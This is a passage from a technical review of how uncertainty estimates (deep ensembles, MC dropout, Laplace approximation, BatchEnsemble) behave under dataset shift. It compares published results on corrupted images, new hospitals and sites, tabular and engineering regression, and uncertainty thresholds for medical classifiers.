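In an earlier paper, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift* (2021), Xia, Han and Mascolo tested dropout and an ensemble, but not the Laplace approximation, on damaged ECG recordings. They added noise, lowered the sampling rate, or replaced 20% to 80% of the signal with zeros. Their classifier chose between normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and other rhythms.

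Accuracy fell as the damage increased, but predictive entropy did not rise reliably. When segments were missing, the ensemble stayed relatively accurate, while its entropy fell slightly and its ECE rose slightly. A blank segment may remove irregular features that made the network's predictions less certain, although Xia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The ensemble could react to noise very differently from one recording to another. On one normal recording, noise reduced its probability for "normal" from over 0.5 to 0.34 and raised its entropy to about 1.1 nats, the maximum for three classes, though its answer was still right. On a recording with another type of abnormality, noise led the ensemble to predict atrial fibrillation instead. Xia and colleagues concluded that ensembles gave slightly better uncertainty estimates than the alternatives, but that none of the methods became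 uncertain enough as accuracy fell.

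## Comparisons on corrupted images and at other sites

The electrocardiograms from other hospitals combined several kinds of shift. Researchers avoid this by corrupting photographs artificially. They keep the correct labels and increase the corruption in steps, so they can compare the fall in accuracy with the rise in uncertainty. Tests at new sites are less controlled, but they show whether the same pattern holds for shifts that occur naturally.

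### A benchmark with graded corruption

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They tested ensembles of ten networks, MC dropout, temperature scaling and variational inference, which learns a Gaussian distribution over the weights during training. They also tested dropout and variational inference on the last layer alone. They described the Laplace approximation as popular but did not test it.

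Ovadia and colleagues began with handwritten digits, which they rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts. All the methods lost accuracy at similar rates, but some stayed much more confident in their wrong answers than others. On images of letters, where every answer was wrong, most methods' predictions still had very low entropy. Variational inference did best in these tests, but it was hard to train on larger datasets. They warn that the methods ranked differently on other data.

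The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparisons used 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths, making 80 corrupted versions of each test set. Accuracy and calibration worsened as the corruption got stronger. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE across these versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
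| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, and the ensemble's ECE was at most 0.053 on three quarters of the corrupted ImageNet versions. On those versions, its average confidence must therefore have fallen nearly as far as its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout was as well calibrated as the ensemble on a typical corruption but less well calibrated on the worst ones.

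On ImageNet, however, dropout looks better by ECE than by Brier score. Its confidence matched its accuracy better, but its predictions were worse overall, with a median Brier score of 0.754 compared with 0.733 for the single network and 0.726 for temperature scaling (the ensemble's was 0.667). This doesn't fit the paper's summary that dropout consistently outperformed temperature scaling.

On CIFAR-10, the two last-layer methods had a slightly higher median ECE than the single network. One of them, last-layer variational inference, is the method in the benchmark most similar to the last-layer Laplace approximation, since both put a Gaussian over the final-layer weights and leave the features fixed. They fit that Gaussian differently, so the result is only weak evidence of how Laplace would have done.

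Ovadia and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in the single and dropout networks. The larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong corruption, so extra capacity alone didn't explain the ensemble's results. Abe and colleagues later found that a wider network could match an ensemble, but they compared the two on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and newly collected ones, not corrupted ones.

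**Temperature scaling.** A temperature fitted on clean data worked well under weak corruption but poorly under strong corruption. It cut the single network's median ECE on CIFAR-10 by more than half, but a quarter of the corrupted versions still had an ECE above 0.180. Ovadia and colleagues also tested a classifier that predicted whether somebody would click on an online advertisement, and replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones. Temperature scaling made calibration worse on this data, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097 without it. A likely reason is that the network was slightly underconfident on the validation data, so the fitted temperature was below 1 and made every prediction more confident.

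The ensemble did not always do best on the advertisement data either. Its median ECE was 0.100, no better than the single network's, while dropout's was 0.085. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, but dropout scored better once more than 60% of the category values were random.

**Unknown classes.** Ovadia and colleagues trained a text classifier to sort posts from ten online discussion groups, then tested it on posts from ten other groups and sentences from an unrelated collection. Most methods had the highest entropy on the unrelated sentences, but only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on posts from the other groups. Temperature scaling hardly raised entropy on those posts. It gave CIFAR-10 networks the highest entropy of any method on photographed house numbers, but was much worse calibrated than the ensemble on strongly corrupted photographs.

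Ensembles also did best on DNA sequences, where a classifier trained on ten classes of bacteria was tested on a mixture of those classes and 60 new ones. Even so, more than 35% of the best method's predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with the 10% at most that would be expected if the confidence were accurate.

### How much of the accuracy loss shows up in confidence

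Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested the last-layer Laplace approximation alongside ensembles and dropout. They reported a signed ECE, which equals accuracy minus average confidence and is negative for an overconfident classifier. Subtracting it from accuracy gives the average confidence, so their results show how much each method's confidence changed as its accuracy fell.

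The next table compares the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10, from clean photographs to the highest of five corruption levels. The fourth column gives the fall in confidence as a percentage of the fall in accuracy, so 100% would mean that both fell by the same amount.

| Method | Accuracy, clean → severe | Confidence, clean → severe | Share of the fall registered | ECE, severe |
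|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.925 → 0.689 | 0.970 → 0.906 | 27% | 0.217 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.924 → 0.690 | 0.964 → 0.893 | 30% | 0.203 |
| MC dropout | 0.927 → 0.629 | 0.920 → 0.770 | 50% | 0.141 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.944 → 0.733 | 0.941 → 0.808 | 63% | 0.075 |

All four became less confident with each increase in severity that Seligmann and colleagues tested, but their confidence never fell as much as their accuracy. The ensemble came closest, with a drop in confidence less than two thirds the size of its drop in accuracy.

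At the lowest level of corruption, the ensemble and dropout were well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.014 and 0.011, compared with 0.080 for the single network and 0.074 for the Laplace approximation. A developer who tested only mild corruption could easily conclude that both the ensemble and dropout were safe.

The Laplace approximation differed little from the single network. It lowered average confidence by 0.006 on clean photographs and by 0.013 on severely corrupted ones. As with the electrocardiograms, its Gaussian was probably too narrow to change the averaged probabilities much.

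Dropout lost more accuracy than the other methods, so its confidence had to fall further to match its accuracy. Its confidence did fall more than the ensemble's (by 0.150 against 0.133), but dropout still ended up more overconfident because it made many more errors.

ECE can improve under shift even when uncertainty rises too little, which may have happened with dropout on the electrocardiograms. It did happen with an ensemble of dropout networks, whose ECE fell from 0.031 on clean photographs to 0.011 at the third corruption level, then rose to 0.069 at the fifth. The signed values show that the ensemble was underconfident on clean photographs. Its accuracy then fell faster than its confidence until the two met at the third level, and beyond that level it was overconfident.

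Seligmann and colleagues compared these methods with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which approximates the posterior far more closely. From clean to severely corrupted photographs, the accuracy of HMC's averaged predictions fell from 0.903 to 0.592, and their confidence fell from about 0.835 to 0.646. Confidence thus fell 61% as much as accuracy, about the same share as for the ensemble. HMC had a lower ECE than the ensemble under severe corruption (0.055), mainly because it was underconfident on clean photographs. A better approximation to the posterior did not make confidence follow accuracy more closely here.

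### A fourfold rise that is still too small

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) reported entropy and disagreement as well as calibration, again for networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used four ensemble members and four dropout passes, and measured disagreement as the mutual information defined earlier. Entropy and disagreement are in nats, and the maximum entropy for ten classes is 2.30.

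| Method | Test data | Accuracy | ECE | Entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Clean | 0.941 | 0.034 | 0.073 | – |
| Single network | Severe corruption | 0.558 | 0.323 | 0.327 | – |
| Single network | House numbers | – | – | 0.480 | – |
| MC dropout | Clean | 0.936 | 0.021 | 0.120 | 0.022 |
| MC dropout | Severe corruption | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.449 | 0.088 |
| MC dropout | House numbers | – | – | 0.608 | 0.122 |
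| Deep ensemble | Clean | 0.952 | 0.007 | 0.136 | 0.037 |
| Deep ensemble | Severe corruption | 0.575 | 0.206 | 0.593 | 0.176 |
| Deep ensemble | House numbers | – | – | 0.829 | 0.277 |

Under severe corruption, the ensemble's entropy became 4.4 times as high and its disagreement 4.8 times as high. Either increase would be clear on a plot, but the error rate rose more, from 4.8% to 42.5%, or almost ninefold. If the ensemble was overconfident at every level of confidence, as is likely with an ECE this large, its average confidence was about 0.78. That corresponds to about 22 expected errors per 100 photographs, compared with the more than 42 it made.

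The ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated on clean photographs, with an ECE of 0.007, but its ECE was 29 times as high on corrupted ones. The ensemble, dropout and the single network were all poorly calibrated under corruption, though the ensemble was the best of the three.

Entropy rose further on house numbers, but not nearly as much as it should have. Every prediction was wrong, yet the ensemble's average entropy was only 36% of the maximum. A single prediction with that entropy could give one class a probability of 0.83 and divide the rest equally among the other nine.

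Zamyatin and colleagues also measured how many images of house numbers passed a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs. About 20% passed with the ensemble, and 32% with either the single network or dropout. Dropout raised average entropy on house numbers from 0.480 to 0.608 nats, but it also raised entropy on clean photographs, so it did not separate the two sets of images any better.

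Most of the rise in entropy came from the individual members becoming less certain, not from disagreement between them, in line with Abe and colleagues' results. The members' average entropy, which is the ensemble's entropy minus disagreement, rose from 0.099 to 0.417 nats under severe corruption and accounted for 70% of the ensemble's increase. For dropout, the share was 80%.

These figures also show a flaw in the comparison. The members of an ensemble should be, on average, about as certain as a single network with the same design and training, but their average entropy was 0.099 nats on clean photographs and 0.417 on corrupted ones, against 0.073 and 0.327 for the single network. Their training evidently differed somewhat, so averaging alone did not produce all of the ensemble's extra uncertainty. Dropout was also at a disadvantage, because Zamyatin and colleagues trained the network without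 it and switched it on only at test time.

**A cheaper ensemble.** The main subject of the paper was BatchEnsemble, in which all members share one matrix of weights $W$ per layer. Member $i$ gets its own weights by multiplying every entry of $W$ by a product of two numbers, one for the entry's row and one for its column:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top} .$$

Four members then need 11.2 million parameters, hardly more than one network, while a deep ensemble needs 44.7 million. But the members' disagreement was only 0.002 nats on clean photographs, 0.008 under severe corruption and 0.010 on house numbers. ECE under corruption was 0.308, close to the single network's. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members had nearly identical weights and rarely predicted different labels. Producing several predictions is therefore not enough to get an ensemble's uncertainty if training lets the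 members stay nearly the same.

### New cameras, regions and hospitals

Seligmann and colleagues also used WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. One dataset contains photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras, where the shift is a change of camera location. The table gives results for held-out photographs from the training cameras and for photographs from cameras at new locations.

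| Method | Accuracy, familiar → new | Confidence, familiar → new | ECE, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.813 → 0.708 | 0.917 → 0.848 | 0.104 → 0.140 |
| MC dropout | 0.814 → 0.710 | 0.914 → 0.848 | 0.100 → 0.138 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.810 → 0.694 | 0.836 → 0.746 | 0.028 → 0.053 |
| Ensemble of Laplace networks | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.809 → 0.693 | 0.027 → 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | – → 0.752 | – → 0.767 | – → 0.019 |

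The table leaves out the deep ensemble's familiar-camera results because the published figures can't be right. They give an accuracy of 0.752, the same as at the new locations and well below the single network's 0.813. The other measures are also almost the same for both groups of cameras. Somebody probably evaluated the ensemble on the new locations twice. Seligmann and colleagues' remark that ensembles were less accurate than single networks on familiar cameras seems to rest on this mistake.

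Dropout added nothing on this dataset, since its confidence fell by about as much as the single network's. The Laplace approximation did much better than it had on corrupted photographs. Its confidence fell by 78% as much as its accuracy, compared with 66% for the single network, and its ECE at the new locations was less than half the single network's. The ensemble of Laplace networks lost 0.116 in confidence and 0.097 in accuracy. This is a rare case of confidence falling by more than accuracy, and it made the classifier more underconfident.

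The deep ensemble had the lowest ECE at the new locations, even though all its members started from the same pretrained network and initially differed only in their last layer. Lehmann and colleagues gained little from ensembles built on pretrained encoders, but they kept the encoders frozen. Seligmann and colleagues trained every layer further, so the members could develop different features.

**Satellite images.** The second task was to recognise 62 kinds of buildings and land use in satellite images from later or earlier years than the training images. Seligmann and colleagues reported results for all world regions combined and for the region where each method was least accurate.

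Uncertainty estimates can fail badly at one site without this showing in the overall figure for shifted data. The deep ensemble had an accuracy of 0.569 over all regions and 0.342 in its worst region, a drop of 0.227, but its average confidence was only 0.084 lower there (0.613 against 0.697). The single network did even worse, with confidence 0.035 lower for a 0.208 drop in accuracy, and dropout was nearly the same. In that region the single network was right 31% of the time with an average confidence of 0.836.

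The Laplace approximation lowered worst-region accuracy from 0.310 to 0.217. Drawing 1,000 sets of weights instead of ten raised accuracy only to 0.243, so Seligmann and colleagues attribute the drop more to the approximation than to the sampling. They note that Daxberger and colleagues got better results by starting from other trained networks.

The published signed ECEs for this test imply an average confidence of 0.80 for one Laplace network and 0.18 for an ensemble of five. Averaging could lower confidence that much only if the five networks chose different classes for nearly every image, which is hard to believe. One of the values is probably a misprint, so we can learn little from this result about whether the Laplace approximation became less certain.

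**Estimating wealth.** In a third task, networks estimated the wealth of areas in Africa from satellite images. Because this is a regression task, Seligmann and colleagues measured how far the share of true values inside the prediction intervals fell short of the intended share. For the deep ensemble, the average shortfall was 22.8 percentage points on familiar data and 28.3 on shifted data. For dropout it was 26.7 and 31.6, and for the single network 34.8 and 38.2.

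The assumed noise was the same for every image, so only disagreement between predictions could widen the intervals. The Laplace approximation had shortfalls of 35.7 and 38.7 points, slightly larger than the single network's. Seligmann and colleagues calculated its likelihood in two ways that give the same result only if all samples make the same predictions. The two values were identical to three decimal places, while those for the deep ensemble were far apart. The approximation's Gaussian was evidently so narrow that the samples hardly differed.

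Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, to detect toxic comments and to predict star ratings from reviews by new customers. On both tasks, ensembles were no more accurate than single networks and almost never better calibrated. The researchers suspect that the ensemble members started so close together that they all reached the same solution. Dropout was better calibrated than the single network on the reviews but more overconfident on the comments. Both tests used the same language model, so other models could behave differently.

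Accuracy can fall on images from other hospitals because of batch normalisation rather than the uncertainty method. Seligmann and colleagues found this with Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides whose shifted test images look least like the rest. Their network's batch normalisation rescaled features using averages stored during training, which did not suit the new slides. Replacing them with averages from the test images removed the entire accuracy gap between familiar and shifted slides. It also improved calibration and made results much more consistent across repeated training runs. Without this check, a developer might blame dropout or an ensemble for overconfidence caused by the normalisation layers.

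### Tables of measurements

Uncertainty can also stay almost flat under a shift. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, trained small networks on tables of data. To create a shift, they removed from the training data every row with a value in the top or bottom 2.5% of either of the two most influential numerical columns. They tested on a mixture of these extreme rows and ordinary ones. By their formula, about half of the test rows are extreme, so the ordinary rows dilute any rise in average uncertainty.

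The three classification datasets concerned income, breast cancer and vowel sounds. The values below are in nats.

| Dataset | Method | Epistemic, familiar → shifted | Total, familiar → shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | MC dropout | 0.022 → 0.022 | 0.280 → 0.245 |
| Income | Deep ensemble | 0.027 → 0.031 | 0.291 → 0.253 |
| Breast cancer | MC dropout | 0.004 → 0.007 | 0.032 → 0.024 |
| Breast cancer | Deep ensemble | 0.007 → 0.009 | 0.033 → 0.023 |
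| Vowel sounds | MC dropout | 0.022 → 0.034 | 0.334 → 0.362 |
| Vowel sounds | Deep ensemble | 0.007 → 0.017 | 0.323 → 0.351 |

On the first two datasets, epistemic uncertainty barely changed and total uncertainty fell. On the third, both rose, and the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty more than doubled.

The fall in total uncertainty may be justified. A row with an extreme value in an influential column is often easy to classify, because that value strongly indicates one class. Blørstad and colleagues describe predictive performance as unchanged under the shift, so there may have been little reason for uncertainty to rise. The single network's entropy fell by about as much as the ensemble's on both datasets, which fits this explanation.

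Their regression tests show the opposite problem. On Californian house prices, the ensemble's variance rose from 0.011 to 0.417, almost entirely because its members disagreed more. Its typical error rose only from about 0.10 to 0.18 (a mean squared error of 0.03), so the variance was about 13 times too large, although a few extreme rows may dominate the average. Dropout's variance rose from 0.024 to 0.226, close to its mean squared error of about 0.29, but its typical error had grown to three times the ensemble's. On a dataset about diabetes, neither uncertainty nor error changed much.

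BatchEnsemble performed about as well as deep ensembles in these tests, contrary to what Zamyatin and colleagues found on photographs. Blørstad and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members can't differ much in convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image. They admit that this doesn't explain why the members also agreed in Zamyatin and colleagues' digit network, which had no convolutions.

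### Do prediction intervals widen enough?

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested the 95% intervals of 12 regression methods on seven engineering datasets by counting how many true values fell inside. The methods included deep ensembles and MC dropout but not the Laplace approximation.

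They tested each method at three levels of shift. The first was an ordinary random split. In the soft shift, the new data had a larger share of high values of one physical quantity, such as air temperature at a power plant, but still overlapped with the training data. On most datasets, the ratio of new cases to training cases was about 20 times as high at two standard deviations above the average as at the average itself. In the hard shift, the new conditions were largely or wholly missing from the training data. For example, networks trained on concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older concrete.

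Some of the methods were conformal, meaning they set the width of their intervals from errors on held-out data. On random splits, these methods covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage for the 11 methods that always give an interval was between 40% and 75%, instead of the intended 95%. If the errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the stated standard deviations would have been too small by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7.

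Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in how the methods ranked under hard shift, though with only seven datasets they could have missed a real one. The methods did fail for different reasons. Intervals from decision-tree methods stopped changing beyond the training range. Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage, but only with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the target, which would be useless to an engineer.

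Ensembles ranked their errors correctly but made their intervals too narrow, the same weakness they showed on corrupted photographs. Multiplying the widths by a constant could fix this, but choosing the constant requires labeled data from the new conditions. Tuning on the original data was no substitute, because improvements there did not predict improvements under hard shift (correlation 0.04).

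In two datasets, the relation between inputs and answers changed while the inputs stayed mostly within the training range. In one, networks trained on jet engines with compressor faults were given data from engines that also had fan faults. In the other, an air-quality sensor calibrated from spring to autumn kept running through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter values fell outside the earlier range. Because the inputs largely resembled the training data, a method that uses only inputs had little basis for widening its intervals.

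The 12th method could decline to answer when the calibration data contained too little information about a new case. It declined 85% of cases under hard shift on average, and 98% on the five datasets that required extrapolation. Its coverage was near 95% on the cases it answered, with exceptions such as the concrete data, where it covered only 67% of the few cases it accepted.

### The results side by side

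In the table, "enough" means that confidence fell by about as much as accuracy, or that intervals and variances grew in line with the errors.

| Study | Shift | Method | Did uncertainty rise? | Was the rise enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Corrupted ImageNet photographs | Deep ensemble | Yes | Nearly, on three quarters of the corrupted versions |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Posts from new discussion groups | Deep ensemble | Yes, consistently | Not measured |
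| Seligmann and colleagues | Severely corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | Deep ensemble | Yes | No, 63% of the accuracy loss |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Severely corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | MC dropout | Yes | No, 50% of the accuracy loss |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Severely corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | Last-layer Laplace | Slightly | No, 30% of the accuracy loss |
| Seligmann and colleagues | New camera locations | MC dropout | Yes, like a single network | No, 63% of the accuracy loss |
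| Seligmann and colleagues | New camera locations | Last-layer Laplace | Yes | Nearly, 78% of the accuracy loss |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | Severely corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | Deep ensemble | Yes, entropy 4.4 times as high | No, ECE 0.206 |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | Severely corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | MC dropout | Yes, entropy 3.7 times as high | No, ECE 0.251 |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | House numbers | Deep ensemble | Yes | No, 20% passed as familiar |
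| Blørstad and colleagues | Extreme rows, income and breast cancer | Deep ensemble, MC dropout | Epistemic barely, total fell | Possibly no rise needed |
| Blørstad and colleagues | Extreme rows, vowel sounds | Deep ensemble, MC dropout | Yes | Unclear |
| Blørstad and colleagues | Extreme rows, house prices | Deep ensemble | Yes, sharply | More than enough |
| Blørstad and colleagues | Extreme rows, house prices | MC dropout | Yes, sharply | Roughly, but with much larger errors |
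| Lawal and colleagues | Conditions missing from training | 11 methods, including ensembles and dropout | Depends on the method | No, 40–75% coverage instead of 95% |

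## What must stay consistent across validation sets

Uncertainty usually rose in the comparisons so far, but often by too little, and the shortfall varied between datasets. Developers who want to use a classifier at a second hospital therefore have to decide what should stay the same as at the first. They could require equal uncertainty values, equally good calibration, or the same error rate among the predictions that a fixed threshold accepts, and a classifier can meet one of these requirements and fail the others.

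### Values, calibration and accepted errors

A method's uncertainty should differ between validation sets when its accuracy does. If a classifier makes more errors at one hospital than at another but its entropy histograms are identical at both, its uncertainty has not risen with its error rate, so the matching histograms are not evidence that the method is robust.

Stable calibration is a better goal because it requires confidence to change with accuracy. Calibration at every level of confidence also limits the error rate among accepted predictions. If a hospital accepts only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.85, on average at most 15% of those predictions will be wrong.

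The error rate can still change a lot within that limit. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated at two hospitals, and every accepted prediction has a confidence of either 0.98 or 0.88. At the first hospital, 80% of accepted predictions have the higher value, so $0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.12 = 4\%$ are wrong. At the second, only 20% have the higher value, so 10% are wrong, which is two and a half times the error rate at the first.

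The third candidate is the accepted error rate, the share of accepted predictions that are wrong when the threshold stays the same. It works with any uncertainty measure, not only probabilities. It also supports trust more directly than the other two, because it covers the predictions that no doctor checks. It should be reported with the rejection rate, since a classifier can keep its accepted error rate low by rejecting nearly everything.

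Let $e$ be the classifier's overall error rate, $s$ the share of its errors that the threshold rejects, and $c$ the share of all cases that it accepts. The accepted error rate is

$$a = \frac{e\,(1-s)}{c} .$$

If $e$ doubles and $c$ does not increase, $a$ stays the same only if $1-s$, the share of errors the threshold misses, falls by at least half. The threshold therefore has to catch a larger share of errors under harmful shift than it did on in-distribution data.

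### Four hospitals with one threshold

Suppose developers choose a threshold at their home hospital and apply it unchanged at hospitals B, C and D. Each hospital has 1,000 cases.

| Hospital | Errors | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Accepted error rate (95% interval) | Share of errors rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 100 | 850 | 34 | 4.0% (2.9–5.5%) | 66% | 84 |
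| B | 220 | 650 | 26 | 4.0% (2.7–5.8%) | 88% | 156 |
| C | 200 | 840 | 126 | 15.0% (12.7–17.6%) | 37% | 86 |
| D | 100 | 400 | 16 | 4.0% (2.5–6.4%) | 84% | 516 |

At B, the classifier makes more than twice as many errors as at home, but its uncertainty also rises, so the threshold rejects 35% of cases instead of 15% and the accepted predictions are as reliable as they were at home. If the threshold had rejected 35% of cases but caught only 66% of the errors, the same share as at home, 11.5% of the accepted predictions would have been wrong.

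C's rejection rate is 16%, almost the same as on the in-distribution data. Someone monitoring uncertainty without labels would conclude that nothing had changed, although errors have doubled and the error rate among accepted predictions is nearly four times as high.

The model is as accurate at D as at the home hospital, so its uncertainty should not have risen. Yet the threshold rejects 60% of cases there. Doctors at D would review about six correct predictions for every error they caught, compared with 1.3 at the home hospital. A different scanner could cause this if it changes the images without making them harder to classify. Judged only by the error rate on accepted cases, D would look as good as B.

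Hospitals B and D are also hard to tell apart without labels. The rejection rate rises at both, and we can't tell from the rate whether the additional rejections are errors, so a jump in rejections is a reason to collect labels.

### A threshold that rejected half the slides to no benefit

Actual tests of fixed thresholds have produced most of these patterns, and one that the example leaves out. In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) trained dropout networks to distinguish follicular lymphoma from follicular hyperplasia, a benign condition that can look very similar. Dropout variance worked well on familiar slides. At two of the image resolutions, rejecting the most uncertain 10% of slides let the networks detect every lymphoma with about 2% false alarms.

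They then trained networks only on slides from their own hospital and tested them on slides from other hospitals. The AUROC for separating the two diagnoses was 1.0 in internal validation but 0.63 to 0.69 on the external test. A variance threshold of 0.03 rejected at most 10% of the internal predictions but more than half of the external ones.

The accepted external predictions were no more accurate than the full external set, so rejecting a random half would have worked equally well. Syrykh and colleagues report the 63–69% range once as AUROC and once as accuracy, so the exact error rate is unclear. Variance was higher on external slides, probably because they were prepared and stained differently, but it did not distinguish misclassified slides from correctly classified ones. The rejection rate was high, as in D, and the accepted predictions were unreliable, as in C.

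Syrykh and colleagues still consider the jump in rejections a useful warning about the whole set of slides. They suggest collecting the uncertain slides before deployment and retraining on them. They report that training on slides from several sources fixed the loss of accuracy.

One threshold may not suit every class either. Their network's typical uncertainty was lower when it predicted lymphoma (0.02) than when it predicted hyperplasia (0.04). With a separate threshold for each predicted class, it reached perfect accuracy on familiar slides after rejecting 23% of them, whereas a single threshold required rejecting 36%. A single threshold could therefore reject more slides from a hospital that sees more hyperplasia, even if its slides were no harder.

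### Thresholds fixed in advance for lung cancer

A threshold chosen after looking at the test data can seem more reliable than it is. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, found this flaw in several earlier studies. They used only training data to set thresholds for their own networks, which distinguished two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

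The software cuts a slide into small tiles and runs each through the network 30 times with dropout on. The standard deviation of the 30 predictions is the tile's uncertainty. The software discards tiles whose uncertainty is above one threshold and averages the uncertainty of the rest to get the slide's uncertainty. It rejects the slide if that average is above a second threshold and accepts it otherwise. Both thresholds are the values that best separated correct from incorrect predictions in cross-validation within the training data.

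| Test data | Accuracy of ordinary network, all cases | Accuracy of dropout network, accepted cases | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancers, CPTAC (several institutions) | 85.3% | 97.5% | 66–100% |
| Lung cancers, Mayo Clinic | 94.1% | 100% | 71–95% |
| Squamous cell carcinomas of other organs | 98.6% | 99.8% | 66% |
| Adenocarcinomas of other organs | 76.3% | 95.2% | 59% |

The ranges in the last column cover networks trained on different numbers of slides, while the accuracies come from networks trained on all 941.

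Accepted predictions were much more reliable on the CPTAC cancers and on adenocarcinomas of other organs, as they were at hospital B. The results for squamous cell carcinomas look more like those at hospital D. The ordinary network misclassified only about 10 of the 700 slides, but the threshold rejected 238. If the dropout network was about as accurate as the ordinary one, nearly all of those rejections were unnecessary.

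Dolezal and colleagues also applied the network to 4,015 tumours of other types, for which neither answer could be right. The threshold rejected 78.5% of them and accepted the other 862.

These results are encouraging for thresholds that developers fix in advance, but the table compares all of one network's predictions with only the easier ones from another. Rejecting hard cases raises accuracy with any reasonable uncertainty estimate, including an ordinary network's confidence. The Mayo Clinic set was also small, with 190 cancers. When none of $n$ accepted predictions is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, or roughly 2% here, so the perfect score isn't clearly better than the 2.5% error rate on CPTAC.

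The benefit also depended on the balance of the training data. When one cancer type was ten times as common as the other, the accepted predictions in cross-validation were no better than an ordinary network's predictions on all cases. A threshold for a rare disease may therefore fail even before the classifier is used at another hospital.

Variety in the training data may explain why the lung thresholds transferred better than the lymphoma threshold. The lung networks were trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas, which pools slides from many institutions, while the lymphoma networks in the failed test were trained on slides from one hospital. The tasks also differ, so this comparison can't show whether training variety made the difference.

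### Muscle area in four groups of patients

In *Reliable Radiologic Skeletal Muscle Area Assessment*, Ahmed, Parker and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble of ten networks to measure muscle area on CT scans. The task is segmentation rather than classification, but it raises the same question about thresholds. They counted a measurement as wrong if it differed from a manual one by more than 2.5%, and chose thresholds separately for each group of patients.

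Some threshold values appear in more than one group, which shows the effect a common threshold would have had. One uncertainty measure was the standard deviation of the ten area estimates divided by their mean. The table shows the results at a threshold of 1.00.

| Patients | Scans | Wrong, all scans | Rejected | Share of errors rejected | Wrong, accepted scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 109 | 32% | 29% | 43% | 20 of 77 (26%) |
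| Ovarian | 154 | 73% | 71% | 82% | 20 of 45 (44%) |

The training data included images from the pancreatic group but none from the ovarian group, whose scans were also noisier. Uncertainty rose sharply on the ovarian scans, and the threshold caught nearly twice the share of errors, but the accepted measurements were still much less reliable than those from the pancreatic group. To keep the accepted error rate at 26%, the threshold would have had to catch about 90% of the errors.

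A second comparison shows how a change in the definition of an error can distort such results. At a variance threshold of 0.20, 19 of 35 accepted colorectal measurements were wrong, compared with 12 of 56 pancreatic ones. The colorectal error rate may be higher partly because it includes mistakes in selecting a slice of the scan, which the software does before outlining the muscle. The total number of colorectal errors matches the published results for automatically selected slices, while the pancreatic total is within one of the result for manually selected slices.

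If so, some colorectal errors came from measuring the wrong slice. Ten networks can outline the muscle in that slice identically, so differences between their outlines can't reveal the mistake. The mismatched "normal" label in the German electrocardiograms caused a similar problem.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest two ways to set a threshold for a new group. One uses a labelled sample to balance missed errors against unnecessary reviews. The other rejects a chosen percentage of the group, such as the most uncertain 15%. A fixed percentage keeps the doctors' workload predictable, but they lose the warning they would get from a rise in rejections. It also can't protect patients at a hospital like B, where the model makes 220 errors in 1,000 cases. Even if all 150 rejected predictions were wrong, 70 errors would remain among the 850 accepted ones, an error rate of 8.2%.

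### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

A hospital with an ensemble but no labels can still count how often two members of the ensemble predict different classes. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022) compared networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. They found that this disagreement rate was often close to the networks' error rate on new data from the same source as the training data.

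The explanation rests on calibration. For one input, let $v_k$ be the share of networks that predict class $k$, counting over all possible random starts. Two networks picked at random agree with probability $\sum_k v_k^2$, so they disagree with probability

$$1 - \sum_k v_k^2 .$$

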